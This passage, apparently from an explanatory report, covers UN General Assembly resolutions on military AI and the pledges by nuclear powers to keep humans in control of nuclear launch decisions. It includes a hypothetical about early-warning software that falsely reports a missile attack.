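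The General Assembly has the widest membership of these forums. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had introduced. Through it, the Assembly asked governments for their views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which meant the uses of military AI that the CCW talks leave out. A year later the Assembly scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. Participants could discuss target nominations but had no mandate to write rules.

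### Human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear powers have been more willing to make promises about nuclear weapons than about targeting software. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. An early version of the American political declaration contained a similar commitment, but the version that governments endorsed later in 2023 did not. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

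The 2022 wording is stronger than the 2024 promise because it covers "informing" a decision as well as making it. Suppose early-warning software reports 20 incoming missiles when there are none, and a president has ten minutes to respond. The 2024 promise would be kept as long as the president alone decided whether to launch, even if nobody had checked the software. The 2022 wording also covers the warning, but it does not specify what a human must check or how, and Russia and China have not made the same pledge.

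In late 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, with the United States and Russia among those voting against it. No agreement lets inspectors examine such software, and designing one would be hard because governments keep their warning systems secret, partly so that an enemy cannot learn how to deceive the systems.
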